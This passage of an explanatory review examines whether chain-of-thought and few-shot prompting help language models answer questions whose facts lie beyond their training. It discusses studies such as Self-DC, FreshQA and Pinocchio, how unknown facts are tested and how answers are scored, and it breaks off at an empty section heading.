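# Chain-of-thought and few-shot prompting on questions beyond a language model's knowledge

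## The prompting methods and what it means for a model not to know

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. The text a user gives it is called the prompt, and changing the prompt can change the answer considerably. Few-shot prompting puts a few example questions with their answers, called demonstrations, before the real question. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting gets the model to write out reasoning before it answers. Both methods often improve answers in mathematics and logic, but several studies found that neither works better than asking directly when the model never learned the answer to a factual question.

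A model's parametric knowledge consists of the facts it learned in training, which are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In a closed-book test, the model can use only this knowledge, while an open-book test adds documents to the prompt. The two kinds of prompt differ little in form. *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering* (Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2022) used fifteen question-answer pairs in its closed-book prompt and added a paragraph of evidence before each question for the open-book version.

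### One question asked five ways

Answering the question "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" requires knowing only that the rock band made its debut at the Boardwalk club in Manchester. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use this fact as an example of one that takes no chain of deductions to reach. The table shows the question in each form, with invented replies.

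| Method | Prompt | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | Where did Oasis play their first gig? Give only the final answer. | The Boardwalk. |
| Few-shot prompting | Which ocean contains the Java Trench? The Indian Ocean. Who wrote *To Kill a Mockingbird*? Harper Lee. Where did Oasis play their first gig? | The Boardwalk. |
| Zero-shot CoT | Where did Oasis play their first gig? Let's think step by step. | Oasis formed in Manchester, so a local club is likely. They first played at the Boardwalk. The answer is the Boardwalk. |
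| Few-shot CoT | Which ocean contains the Java Trench? The trench runs south of Java, and the sea south of Java is the Indian Ocean. The answer is the Indian Ocean. Where did Oasis play their first gig? | Oasis formed in Manchester, so a local club is likely. They first played at the Boardwalk. The answer is the Boardwalk. |
| Reasoning model | Where did Oasis play their first gig? | A long passage of reasoning, which nobody asked for, and then: the Boardwalk. |

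In direct answering, the model answers without first writing out its reasoning. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) prompted for this with wording such as "immediately generate the answer", then checked how early the answer appeared in the output, because a model may reason anyway. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) call this a requested direct answer. They compare it with a forced direct answer, in which the experimenter writes the start of the answer into the model's reply and normally cuts the model off after 16 more tokens.

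Few-shot CoT came before zero-shot CoT. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added reasoning between the question and the answer in each few-shot example, and wrote eight such examples by hand for most of their arithmetic tests. A few months later, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples and added only the sentence "Let's think step by step". They prompt the model once for its reasoning, then again with that reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", so that a program can extract the answer.

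A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought without being asked, because its developers trained it to. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one way to do this. For each training question, an early version called R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts, each with its reasoning inside one pair of markers and its answer inside another. A program rewarded correct answers and the proper layout, and ignored the content of the reasoning. Training then made each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards. The method needs questions whose answers a program can check, so the training was limited to fields like mathematics and coding. DeepSeek-AI report that R1-Zero did less well at open-domain question answering, and they added other kinds of training for the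 final model.

Reasoning of this sort is now the default. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. To get a direct answer from those models, an experimenter has to request or force one.

### Why researchers expected the methods to help

Early evidence on demonstrations came from factual questions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that demonstrations raised the model's closed-book accuracy from 64.3% to 71.2% on TriviaQA, from 14.6% to 29.9% on Natural Questions and from 14.4% to 41.5% on WebQuestions, without any change to its weights. The paper tentatively attributes the two larger gains to GPT-3 adapting to questions, or a style of answer, unlike those in its training data. If so, the demonstrations showed GPT-3 how to answer with facts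 it had already learned.

The case for CoT was based on arithmetic. Wei and colleagues argued that writing out steps lets a model split a problem into parts and spend more computation on harder problems. Kojima and colleagues raised one GPT-3 model's accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by adding a single sentence to the prompt. The same sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge.

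Wei and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning helps only by activating knowledge from training. When the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, where it could no longer affect the answer, accuracy fell to about the level of ordinary few-shot prompting. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots did no better. They concluded that the reasoning steps help in ways beyond activating knowledge. But a word problem usually states the numbers it needs, so the experiment is a poor guide to questions where the only difficulty is finding the fact. They also found that CoT gave very small gains or lowered accuracy on single-step problems, which are closer to that case.

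### What a model may be missing

The clearest case of a model not knowing something is an event after its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions, most of them sorted by how often their answers change. The breed of dog that Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping never changes. The number of models Tesla offers changes over several years, and Brad Pitt's most recent film changes within a year or so.

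Other facts are old enough to be in the training data but so rare that the model never learned them. How often this happens depends heavily on the model's size. Calderon and colleagues tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of them, and the 27-billion-parameter version 23%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to store 2% to 5%.

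A model can also store a fact and fail to produce it. It may correctly answer where Oasis first played but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The same frontier models that stored nearly everything could not directly recall 26% to 34% of the facts. Rarity also affects recall. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning helps models recall some stored facts, and *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that this holds even for questions with no steps to work through.

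Compositional questions need the answers to several sub-questions, and missing one is enough to make a model fail. Lazaridou and colleagues quote a question about how Yeshahework Yilma's mother was related to the man who was Ethiopia's emperor from 1930 to 1974. A model may well have learned that the emperor was Haile Selassie but nothing about the mother.

Finally, some questions have no known answer. Nobody recorded what most medieval farmers ate on a particular day, so more training data would not help. Other questions rest on a false premise, which the model should reject. FreshQA includes a question about which round Novak Djokovic lost in at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play. A question like this can also involve missing knowledge, since a model whose data end in 2021 lacks the fact that would expose the mistake.

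An "unknown question" here is one whose answer depends on a fact absent from the model's parametric knowledge. This includes questions about recent events or facts the model never learned, and compositional questions for which it lacks part of the needed information. It excludes questions about facts the model stores but cannot retrieve. This exclusion is the hardest to apply in practice because an observer sees the same wrong answer in both cases.

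### How researchers test for a missing fact

The easiest test is whether an event happened after the model's cutoff, in which case the model should not know about it. Vu and colleagues point out that such a model can still answer correctly from stale knowledge. When they wrote, the series *Succession* had won the latest Emmy for best drama, but it had also won in 2020, so a model with data up to 2021 could give the right answer. They also found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had seen information from after their stated cutoffs. The test also can't show that a model knows about an event from before the cutoff, since the model may never have learned about it.

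Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question several times. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) collected six answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, with three demonstrations in the prompt. One answer was greedy: the model took the most probable token at each step. The other five used a temperature of 0.5, which adds some randomness but still favours the most probable tokens. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

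Models answered about 66% of TriviaQA questions correctly all six times and about 30% incorrectly all six times. On Natural Questions, the figures were about 31% and 62%. Models gave a mix of right and wrong answers to under 6% of questions. Simhi and colleagues treat six correct answers as knowledge and six wrong answers as a lack of knowledge.

They then sort hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, by the model's knowledge and its certainty, measured for example by the probability of the answer's first token. If the model knows the fact, a confident error is "certainty misalignment" and an unconfident one is "hesitation". If it doesn't, a confident error is an "uninformed guess" and an unconfident one is "informed hedging". When models knew the fact but still answered wrongly, between 9% and 43% of their errors were confident, depending on the model, the question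 set and the measure of certainty. High confidence therefore does not establish whether a model knows the fact.

The sampling test can be wrong both when it labels a question "known" and when it labels one "unknown". A "known" label may not hold when the prompt changes. When Simhi and colleagues changed the wording around questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, between 3% and 14% of the answers became wrong. For example, Llama first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses.

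An "unknown" label can be wrong because the scoring was too strict, though a manual check found this in only one of 40 cases. The larger concern is that a model may encode a fact but never produce it. Low-temperature samples stay close to the greedy answer, so six failed attempts may be nearly the same attempt repeated.

To check these labels, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards true answers without giving it new information. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of errors on "known" facts and 5% to 7% of errors on "unknown" ones. This gap supports the labels, but it is not strong proof that the models lacked the "unknown" facts, because steering also failed to correct around four in five errors on facts they demonstrably had.

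Calderon and colleagues designed a test that is more likely to detect a stored fact. They give the model the Wikipedia passage in which the fact appears, cut just before the answer, and have it either finish the sentence or answer a question about it. The model responds eight times to each task, with reasoning switched off so that it cannot deduce the fact instead. Its score on a task is c / (c + i), where c is the number of correct responses and i the number of incorrect ones. Five correct responses, two incorrect and one too vague to grade would give 5/7, or 0.71. They count a fact as stored if the model scores above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks. They count it as known only if the model scores above 0.5 on all four of a further set of questions, which ask about the fact in both directions and in different words. The method needs a source text the model probably trained on, and results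 may differ for facts outside Wikipedia.

### How to score the answers

Suppose a model is given ten questions. Under direct answering, it abstains on two by responding "I don't know" and answers the other eight, five correctly and three incorrectly. Four of the correct answers match the reference word for word. The fifth is "Boardwalk club in Manchester", where the reference is "Boardwalk club". One of the incorrect answers, to another question about the same gig, is "Haçienda club", and the other two share no words with their references. Now suppose the model repeats these eight answers under CoT and also attempts the remaining two questions, getting one exactly right and the other entirely wrong.

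| Measure | Calculation | Direct answering | CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | answers ÷ questions | 8/10 = 80% | 10/10 = 100% |
| Judged accuracy | answers that a judge marks correct ÷ answers | 5/8 = 62.5% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Hallucination rate | false answers ÷ questions | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Exact match | answers identical to the reference ÷ questions | 4/10 = 40% | 5/10 = 50% |
| Token F1 | average word overlap across all questions | 0.52 | 0.62 |

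Token F1 combines precision P, the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer: F1 = 2PR / (P + R). "Boardwalk club in Manchester" has a precision of 2/4 and a recall of 2/2, so its F1 is 0.67, while its exact match score is 0. "Haçienda club" is false but has an F1 of 0.5 because it shares one word of two with the reference. CoT raises this imaginary model's exact match and F1 scores, but it also lowers judged accuracy and increases the hallucination rate.

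Human and automatic judges both seem reliable enough on short factual answers. For FreshQA, two of the researchers agreed on 99% of a sample when they marked only the main answer, and on 96% when a response with any false detail counted as wrong. Their automatic judge agreed with people about 96% of the time under either rule.

Abstention causes more trouble because researchers score it differently. GPT-4 declined to answer 60% of FreshQA's fast-changing questions, and ChatGPT declined 16%. Vu and colleagues give credit only for a definite answer, so a refusal normally counts as a failure. Calderon and colleagues leave unattempted responses out of the grade, so a model can decline often without lowering its grade.

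## The experiments that found little or no gain over direct answering

Language models correctly answer some questions about events that happened after their training data ends. *Self-DC* (2024), by Wang, Xue and colleagues, is the study that most directly reports that chain-of-thought does little to help them answer more of these questions correctly. Wang, Xue and colleagues were mainly developing a method for deciding when a model should search the web, and ran the tests without search as a baseline. They published a revised version in 2025 with more questions and a newer model, and some of its results contradict this finding.

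### Building questions from recent events

Wang and colleagues wanted compositional questions that need at least one fact from after the cutoff. They built a dataset, CuQA (Compositional unknown Question-Answering), in five mostly automatic steps:

1. They assumed a cutoff date and collected later events from Wikipedia's page for 2023. Their example of a cutoff is April 2023, the date for GPT-4 Turbo.
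2. For each event, a program picked one of the names in it at random, such as a country. A language model then wrote a question with that name as its answer.
3. The language model wrote a passage about the same name from its own knowledge.
4. The model wrote a second question from the passage. About four times in nine, this question also had the name as its answer. Otherwise it mentioned the name and asked about something else in the passage.
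5. The model merged the two questions into one.

For example, "Did the first AI Safety Summit take place in an African country?" merges a question about where the summit took place with a question about whether the United Kingdom is an African country. The answer is no, because the summit took place in the United Kingdom in 2023. Another question asks which two G7 countries signed a trilateral pact on 18 August 2023. A model with older training data should be able to list the members of the G7 but not identify who signed the pact.

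The researchers made 100 harder questions by merging several of these pairs again. Three annotators removed faulty questions, about 10% of the total in the revised version, and reworded others to sound more natural. The first version of the dataset has 253 questions. The revised one has about 550, and the researchers used 500 for testing.

Wang and colleagues did not check what each model knew, so the cutoff date is the only evidence that a model lacks the facts. In the first version, the annotators also removed questions that turned out to be known, but the revised description does not mention this check. The lack of a check matters most for GPT-4o-mini, the newer model in the revised version, because it dates from July 2024 and its training data may cover some of the events of 2023.

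### What the two versions found

The direct-answering prompt included a request for "just a few words" and ended with "The answer is". The zero-shot CoT prompt added "Let's think step by step" but kept the rest, including the request for a few words. This left the models little room to reason, so similar scores under the two prompts are not surprising.

The few-shot CoT prompt for CuQA contained three worked examples about events of 2023. One of them mistakenly places the 42nd G7 summit in both Germany and Japan, then concludes that different countries hosted the 42nd and 49th summits, although Japan hosted both.

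Wang and colleagues also tested generate-then-read, in which the model writes a background passage and then answers from it. They ran every method on CuQA and FreshQA. The table gives the percentage of answers judged correct, without search. The judge was GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 in the first version and GPT-4o-mini in the revised one, so each time, one of the tested models graded its own answers.

| Version and dataset | Model | Direct | Zero-shot CoT | Few-shot CoT | Generate-then-read |
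|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, CuQA | GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 30.8 | 28.9 | 16.2 | 25.7 |
| 2024, CuQA | GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 25.3 | 24.9 | 31.2 | 26.9 |
| 2024, FreshQA | GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 36.5 | 36.0 | 31.6 | 36.3 |
| 2024, FreshQA | GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 38.3 | 38.3 | 42.0 | 36.3 |
| 2025, CuQA | GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 34.2 | 36.6 | 9.6 | 23.2 |
| 2025, CuQA | GPT-4o-mini | 46.4 | 46.0 | 50.8 | 47.4 |
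| 2025, FreshQA | GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 37.6 | 38.8 | 26.8 | 36.0 |
| 2025, FreshQA | GPT-4o-mini | 53.0 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 52.0 |

Zero-shot CoT changed accuracy by at most 2.4 points in either direction. In the first version, it did worse than direct answering on CuQA with both models, by five questions out of 253 with one and by one question with the other. Chance could easily produce differences of this size.

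In the revised version, Wang and colleagues write that CoT is "usually worse" than direct answering, but their own results contradict this. Zero-shot CoT scored higher on judged accuracy, exact match and F1 in three of the four comparisons. Almost the same sentence appears in the first version, where it fitted the CuQA results better, so they may have kept it after replacing the numbers. Their more cautious statement, that CoT brings no consistent improvement, fits both versions.

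Few-shot CoT had much larger effects, which depended on the model. It lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 in all four tests, by up to 24.6 points, but raised the accuracy of the other two models in all four of their tests, by 2.4 to 5.9 points. A missing fact would not explain why the same examples greatly reduced one model's accuracy while improving that of the others. The drops look more like a problem specific to that model with this prompt.

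Generate-then-read did not help consistently either. On the revised CuQA, it lowered GPT-3.5-turbo-1106's score by 11 points and raised GPT-4o-mini's by one. This would be expected if the models lacked the facts, since a passage generated from a model's own memory can't supply facts the model never learned.

### Three explanations in 2024 and one in 2025

In the first version, Wang and colleagues argue that accuracy without search should ideally be zero, because the questions should be beyond the models' knowledge. Yet direct answering was correct on 25% to 31% of the CuQA questions, which they attribute to the type of question and to hallucination. Their example of the first is the AI Safety Summit question, which a model that has no information about the summit can still get right by answering no. They don't explain the role of hallucination, but presumably a hallucinated answer will sometimes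 be correct.

Their third explanation concerns a different result, that few-shot CoT did not help consistently. They see this as a sign of "poor reasoning and in-context learning capability" on unknown questions. In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the prompt.

Question type and hallucination can therefore explain why accuracy is above zero, but they do not by themselves explain why the prompting methods failed to raise it. The cause could be weak reasoning and learning, or it could be the missing information alone, since even a model that reasons well needs information to reason from. Wang and colleagues did not run tests to distinguish between these possibilities, such as comparing yes/no questions with questions that ask for a name.

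In the revised version, Wang and colleagues drop all three explanations from their discussion of these results and write instead that the results reveal "the complexity of compositional reasoning". This can't be the whole explanation, because zero-shot CoT also changed accuracy by about one point on FreshQA, and they report that more than 77% of its questions need only one step.

The first version also cites an earlier study by a different group as finding a similar effect. *Self-Knowledge Guided Retrieval Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared prompting methods on five datasets, which cover multi-step yes/no questions and questions about time, everyday knowledge, tables and common misconceptions. The table shows the average scores without retrieval.

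| Model | Direct | Zero-shot CoT | Few-shot | Few-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-003) | 56.9 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 65.5 |
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301) | 62.4 | 58.3 | 64.5 | 67.9 |

Asking for reasoning lowered the average score without examples and raised it with them. The result closest to the claim in *Self-DC* is on CommonsenseQA, the test of everyday knowledge, where few-shot CoT scored four to five points below ordinary few-shot prompting. But the researchers did not choose any of the five datasets for containing events after the models' cutoffs. The study shows that CoT can fail on questions that need little reasoning, but it provides little evidence about questions whose facts the models don't know.

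### Old and new facts in FreshQA

FreshQA allows a better test because it separates older knowledge from newer. Vu and colleagues asked researchers and freelancers to write the questions, and left out any whose answers were likely to change more than once a week. The 500 test questions are split almost evenly among four categories, which are questions with false premises and valid questions whose answers never change, change slowly or change fast.

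Vu and colleagues also sorted the questions by whether they concern knowledge from before 2022 or from 2022 onwards, and by the number of steps, or hops, they require. "Who is the CEO of Twitter" is a one-hop question because it states everything needed to look up the answer. A question about the height of the world's tallest building takes more than one hop because the model must first work out which building that is.

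They graded every response in two ways. A response passed relaxed grading if its main answer was correct, and passed strict grading only if it also contained no false or outdated details. One model correctly named Max Verstappen as the latest Formula 1 champion but added a biography with several false details, including a European Formula Three title in 2014, so its response passed only relaxed grading.

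Vu and colleagues measure hallucination by the gap between the two grades. This measure is imperfect because strict grading also fails garbled responses and some that warn their information may be out of date.

In tests run in April 2023, with no prompting method and no search, the strongest models reached an overall accuracy of 46.4% under relaxed grading (GPT-4) and 32.0% under strict grading (ChatGPT). On valid questions under relaxed grading, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 80.9% for knowledge from before 2022 to 14.9% for newer knowledge, and ChatGPT's fell from 76.6% to 12.8%. Larger models were not reliably better on fast-changing facts.

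The researchers tested few-shot prompting and CoT on six Google models. The largest, PaLM, had 540 billion parameters and training data up to 2021. The few-shot demonstrations were five questions from TriviaQA, an older trivia dataset. The table gives PaLM's accuracy in percent, with relaxed grading first and strict grading second.

| Questions | Question alone | Few-shot | CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
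| Never-changing | 31.0 / 15.9 | 54.0 / 54.0 | 60.3 / 46.8 |
| Slow-changing | 14.4 / 11.2 | 19.2 / 19.2 | 20.0 / 9.6 |
| Fast-changing | 2.4 / 0.8 | 5.6 / 5.6 | 4.0 / 0.8 |
| False premise | 0.8 / 0.8 | 1.6 / 0.8 | 6.5 / 4.0 |
| Valid, knowledge before 2022 | 34.8 / 20.6 | 56.7 / 56.7 | 64.5 / 47.5 |
| Valid, knowledge since 2022 | 4.7 / 2.6 | 8.1 / 8.1 | 6.4 / 2.1 |
| Valid, one-hop | 16.4 / 9.3 | 25.7 / 25.7 | 28.4 / 20.5 |
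| Valid, multi-hop | 14.8 / 9.3 | 27.8 / 27.8 | 27.8 / 15.7 |
| All | 12.2 / 7.2 | 20.2 / 20.0 | 22.8 / 15.4 |

Under relaxed grading, CoT raised accuracy by 29.7 points on older knowledge, which the model could have learned, but by only 1.7 points on newer knowledge, which it could not have. CoT beat few-shot prompting by 7.8 points on the older questions but trailed it by 1.7 points on the newer ones. Because the model and methods were the same for both sets of questions, this is stronger evidence about the effect of missing facts than the CuQA results, which include no older questions.

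With relaxed grading, CoT also helped the smaller models mainly on older knowledge. It raised accuracy there by 12.8 points for the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, 11.5 for the 8-billion-parameter PaLM and 8.5 for the largest T5 model, which has 11 billion parameters. The two smallest T5 models gained less than a point. On newer knowledge, none of these five models gained more than 0.4 points, and the smallest lost 3.9.

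The size of PaLM's gains on older facts may partly reflect this version's lack of training in following instructions. Vu and colleagues found that it often produced conversation-like text with stray symbols, and demonstrations would have shown it what a short answer looks like. Flan-PaLM, a version of the same size with instruction training, scored 60.3% on the older questions without demonstrations, which is above PaLM's few-shot score and only about four points below PaLM's score with CoT. A model that already answers concisely may therefore have much less to gain from either method.

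CoT also led PaLM to make more false statements. Strict grading lowered its accuracy by 7.4 points with CoT but only 0.2 points with few-shot prompting. The effect was worse for newer knowledge. The percentages imply that CoT gave the right main answer to about 15 of some 235 questions about newer knowledge, and that only five of those responses passed strict grading because the rest contained an error elsewhere. Few-shot prompting lost none of its 19 correct responses to the same questions, though these numbers are small. For older knowledge, about three-quarters of the correct CoT responses passed.

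Vu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave GPT-4 search results. Lengthening the answers in the demonstrations lowered strict accuracy from 75.6% to 73.0% and left relaxed accuracy at 77.8%. The longer answers gave the model more chances to add false details.

### Judging whether a claim is true

A model can also show what it knows by judging a claim, without having to produce a name or date. *Do Large Language Models Know About Facts?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests this with Pinocchio, a benchmark built from existing collections of fact-checked claims. Students rewrote the claims as 20,713 questions to which a model answers "Yes", "No" or "Not Sure Enough". The seven groups of questions include online rumours, claims in other languages and facts that have changed over time.

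Hu and colleagues tested each model with and without demonstrations, and with and without CoT. *Self-DC* did not test demonstrations without reasoning, so its results can't separate the effect of demonstrations from that of reasoning. The table gives percent accuracy for seven of the models.

| Model | Neither | Zero-shot CoT | Few-shot | Few-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 46.9 | 46.8 | 47.2 | 47.1 |
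| text-davinci-003 | 42.8 | 43.1 | 48.8 | 46.9 |
| Vicuna-13B | 42.6 | 44.0 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 33.2 | 34.2 | 35.5 | 48.5 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 24.6 | 29.9 | 25.9 | 38.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | 31.8 | 22.3 | 36.8 | 35.3 |
| BLOOM-7B | 29.7 | 14.8 | 29.7 | 6.6 |

Neither chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting nor demonstrations made much difference for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose four scores are within 0.4 points of each other. The weaker models' scores varied far more. Hu and colleagues read the responses of models without instruction training and found that long reasoning often led the models away from choosing a label. They report an average gain of 2.1% from CoT for models with instruction training, and 7.3% from demonstrations.

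These scores are all low for a test with three possible answers. "No" is the correct answer to 41.4% of the questions, so a program that always answered "No" would score within six points of GPT-3.5-Turbo. The basic instruction also included the words "show your evidence", which encourages some reasoning even without CoT and may have narrowed the gap between the conditions.

The group of changing facts is the most relevant to questions beyond a model's knowledge. With few-shot CoT, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on this group was 37.4%, below the roughly 58% it would have scored by always answering "Yes". It did better on outdated facts than on updated ones, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the age of its training data.

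In a smaller experiment with 1,400 questions, Hu and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations with reasoning. Increasing the number from one to twelve raised overall accuracy only from 44.0% to 44.7%. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 47.0% on changing facts but fell from 40.0% to 34.0% on health and science. Some of this movement may be noise, since each group had 200 questions. Replacing three ordinary demonstrations with three that contained more complex reasoning lowered overall accuracy from 43.3% to 40.0%.

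### Where CoT helps across many tasks

These results could mean that CoT fails when a fact is missing, or that it does little for factual questions in general. The review by Sprague and colleagues supports the second possibility. They searched 4,642 papers from three machine-learning and language conferences in 2024 and found 110 that compared CoT with direct answering, with 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. Where a paper tried several prompts for either method, they used the best one.

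CoT raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average was 56.8 with CoT and 56.1 without. Sprague and colleagues do not count this 0.7-point difference as a success for CoT, because a fair comparison would give direct answering the same computation.

They also tested 14 models on 20 datasets. On the datasets they classed as knowledge, GPT-4o rose from 82.9% to 88.6% with CoT, and GPT-4o-mini from 73.6% to 83.1%. These gains don't clearly show that reasoning helps with facts, because two of the datasets, MMLU and MMLU Pro, are broad multiple-choice exams that include mathematics. As much as 95% of the gain on MMLU came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

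StrategyQA is another exception, since 10 of the 14 models gained significantly from CoT. Its yes/no questions require a model to combine several facts that the question doesn't mention, and Sprague and colleagues note that its creators designed it to reward breaking a question into steps. A large model could have learned most of these facts, so the result suggests that CoT can help a model connect facts it already has.

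The review is less informative about facts that a model lacks. Its category for encyclopedic knowledge consists mostly of open-book tasks, where the prompt supplies the information, and the review does not separate questions by the date of the facts. It does show that the flat results on CuQA are not unusual for questions outside mathematics and logic, so those results alone do not establish that missing facts were the cause. FreshQA is better evidence for that explanation because PaLM gained from CoT on older facts but not on newer ones.

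### Evidence from newer models

Every model in these experiments is now at least two years old, and none is a reasoning model. No one seems to have published the obvious follow-up, which is to ask a current model about events after its cutoff, with no documents, and compare its answers with reasoning on and off. Current work tests related questions instead, and the comparison has become harder to make. Ariel and colleagues found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing prevented the model from reasoning when the prompt asked for a direct answer.

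*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) comes close to comparing reasoning with direct answering. In its closed-book test, models without search answer questions about facts from a 90-day window. They reason at length before answering, and each model tries every question four times. The test has no matching condition without reasoning, so it measures how often reasoning models succeed but not whether reasoning helped.

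Other benchmarks show that newer models still do badly when they lack recent facts. In *SealQA* (2025), GPT-4o-mini without search scored no more than 22.9% in any of five categories of difficult question, and zero on false premises. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports that models checked claims with similar accuracy without search, and that search raised accuracy by between 27.0 points for Qwen3-8B and 42.1 points for the much larger gpt-oss-120b. These figures exclude abstentions. If reasoning could make up for missing facts, the stronger model should have had a clear lead without search.

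Reasoning helps current models when they have the facts. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) tested Qwen3-30B and Gemini 2.5 with reasoning on and off while supplying a stream of changing information in the prompt. Reasoning improved accuracy by 15.4% on questions that required connecting several facts and by 8.0% on questions that required counting. But according to *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), leading models still struggle with fast-changing topics even with web search and a high reasoning setting. Their main problem is reasoning correctly about what they find when the search results include distracting material.

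## Whether the comparisons are sound

The difference in scores between direct answering and CoT can overstate or understate how much the reasoning helped. The model may have reasoned before its "direct" answer, or the scoring may have favoured answers of a certain length. Many of the differences in the experiments on recent facts are also small enough to be due to chance, and the training data may have contained some of the facts that researchers assumed were missing.

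### Direct answers that contain reasoning

If a model is asked to answer directly but reasons first, its direct-answer score already includes part of the benefit of CoT, so the measured gain is too small. This could have happened in most of the published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues reviewed, and they ran an experiment to see how much it matters.

The comparison covered 29 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered the same questions in three ways: with CoT, with a direct answer requested, and with a direct answer forced by the usual limit of 16 tokens. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (puzzles in logic and language).

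When prompted for the answer alone, the models still wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of the questions in each mathematics set and 32% of those in BIG-Bench Hard. A second language model checked a sample of the responses and found a reasoning step in 63% of the long ones on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, but in at most 1% of the short ones. On MATH-500, 38.0% of the long responses were correct, compared with 17.7% of forced answers and 46.9% of CoT answers to the same questions.

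The most accurate model on both mathematics sets was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that they ran with its reasoning mode off. On 398 MATH-500 questions with numerical answers, CoT raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over requested direct answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones. The model had given long responses to 79% of the requests for a direct answer. If those responses got the full benefit of CoT and the short ones got none, the gain over requested answers should be:

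gain over forced answers × (1 − share of long responses) = 16.0 × 0.21 ≈ 3.4 points

This is close to the 2.7 points they measured.

Comparisons of few-shot prompting have a similar problem. On GSM8K, five demonstrations with bare answers lowered average accuracy by 5.7 points when models were asked for a direct answer, but raised it by 2.9 points when they were forced to give one. In the first case, the demonstrations nearly stopped the models from reasoning, cutting the share of long responses from 43.7% to 4.0%. An experimenter who looked only at the requested answers would conclude that the demonstrations did harm.

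An effect this large seems unlikely to carry over to factual recall. The experiment included no closed-book test of recall. The closest task was HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, but Ariel and colleagues supplied ten passages with each question, so the models did not have to remember anything. On this task, CoT improved Qwen4-Max's score by 2.4 points over requested answers and 2.0 over forced ones. Across the 29 models, CoT raised scores by an average of 0.9 points over requested answers but lowered them by 1.3 compared with forced ones. Reasoning in the direct answers can hide a large gain from CoT only on tasks where CoT produces one.

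CoT also shows small gains on tasks that depend on knowledge when the direct answers it is compared with leave no room for reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared CoT with direct answers that averaged about one token. CoT raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 76 points on GSM8K, but by only 11 on StrategyQA and 5 on a test of sports knowledge, and it lowered accuracy by 10 points on movie recommendations. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, with changes of +70, +5, +5 and −6. These models probably knew many of the facts involved, so the results apply to knowledge tasks in general, not specifically to questions whose facts the models lacked.

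In *Self-DC*, the opposite fault seems more likely, because the zero-shot CoT prompt keeps the direct prompt's ending, "The answer is". This matters most for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI's *gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct* page lists as working only with the older text-completion interface. It continues the prompt from the last word, so it would tend to write the answer immediately under both prompts. The other models receive the phrase as part of a message and can begin their replies in any way, so only the request for a short answer limits their reasoning. Response lengths under each prompt would show whether the two conditions differed in practice.

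### How the length of an answer changes its score

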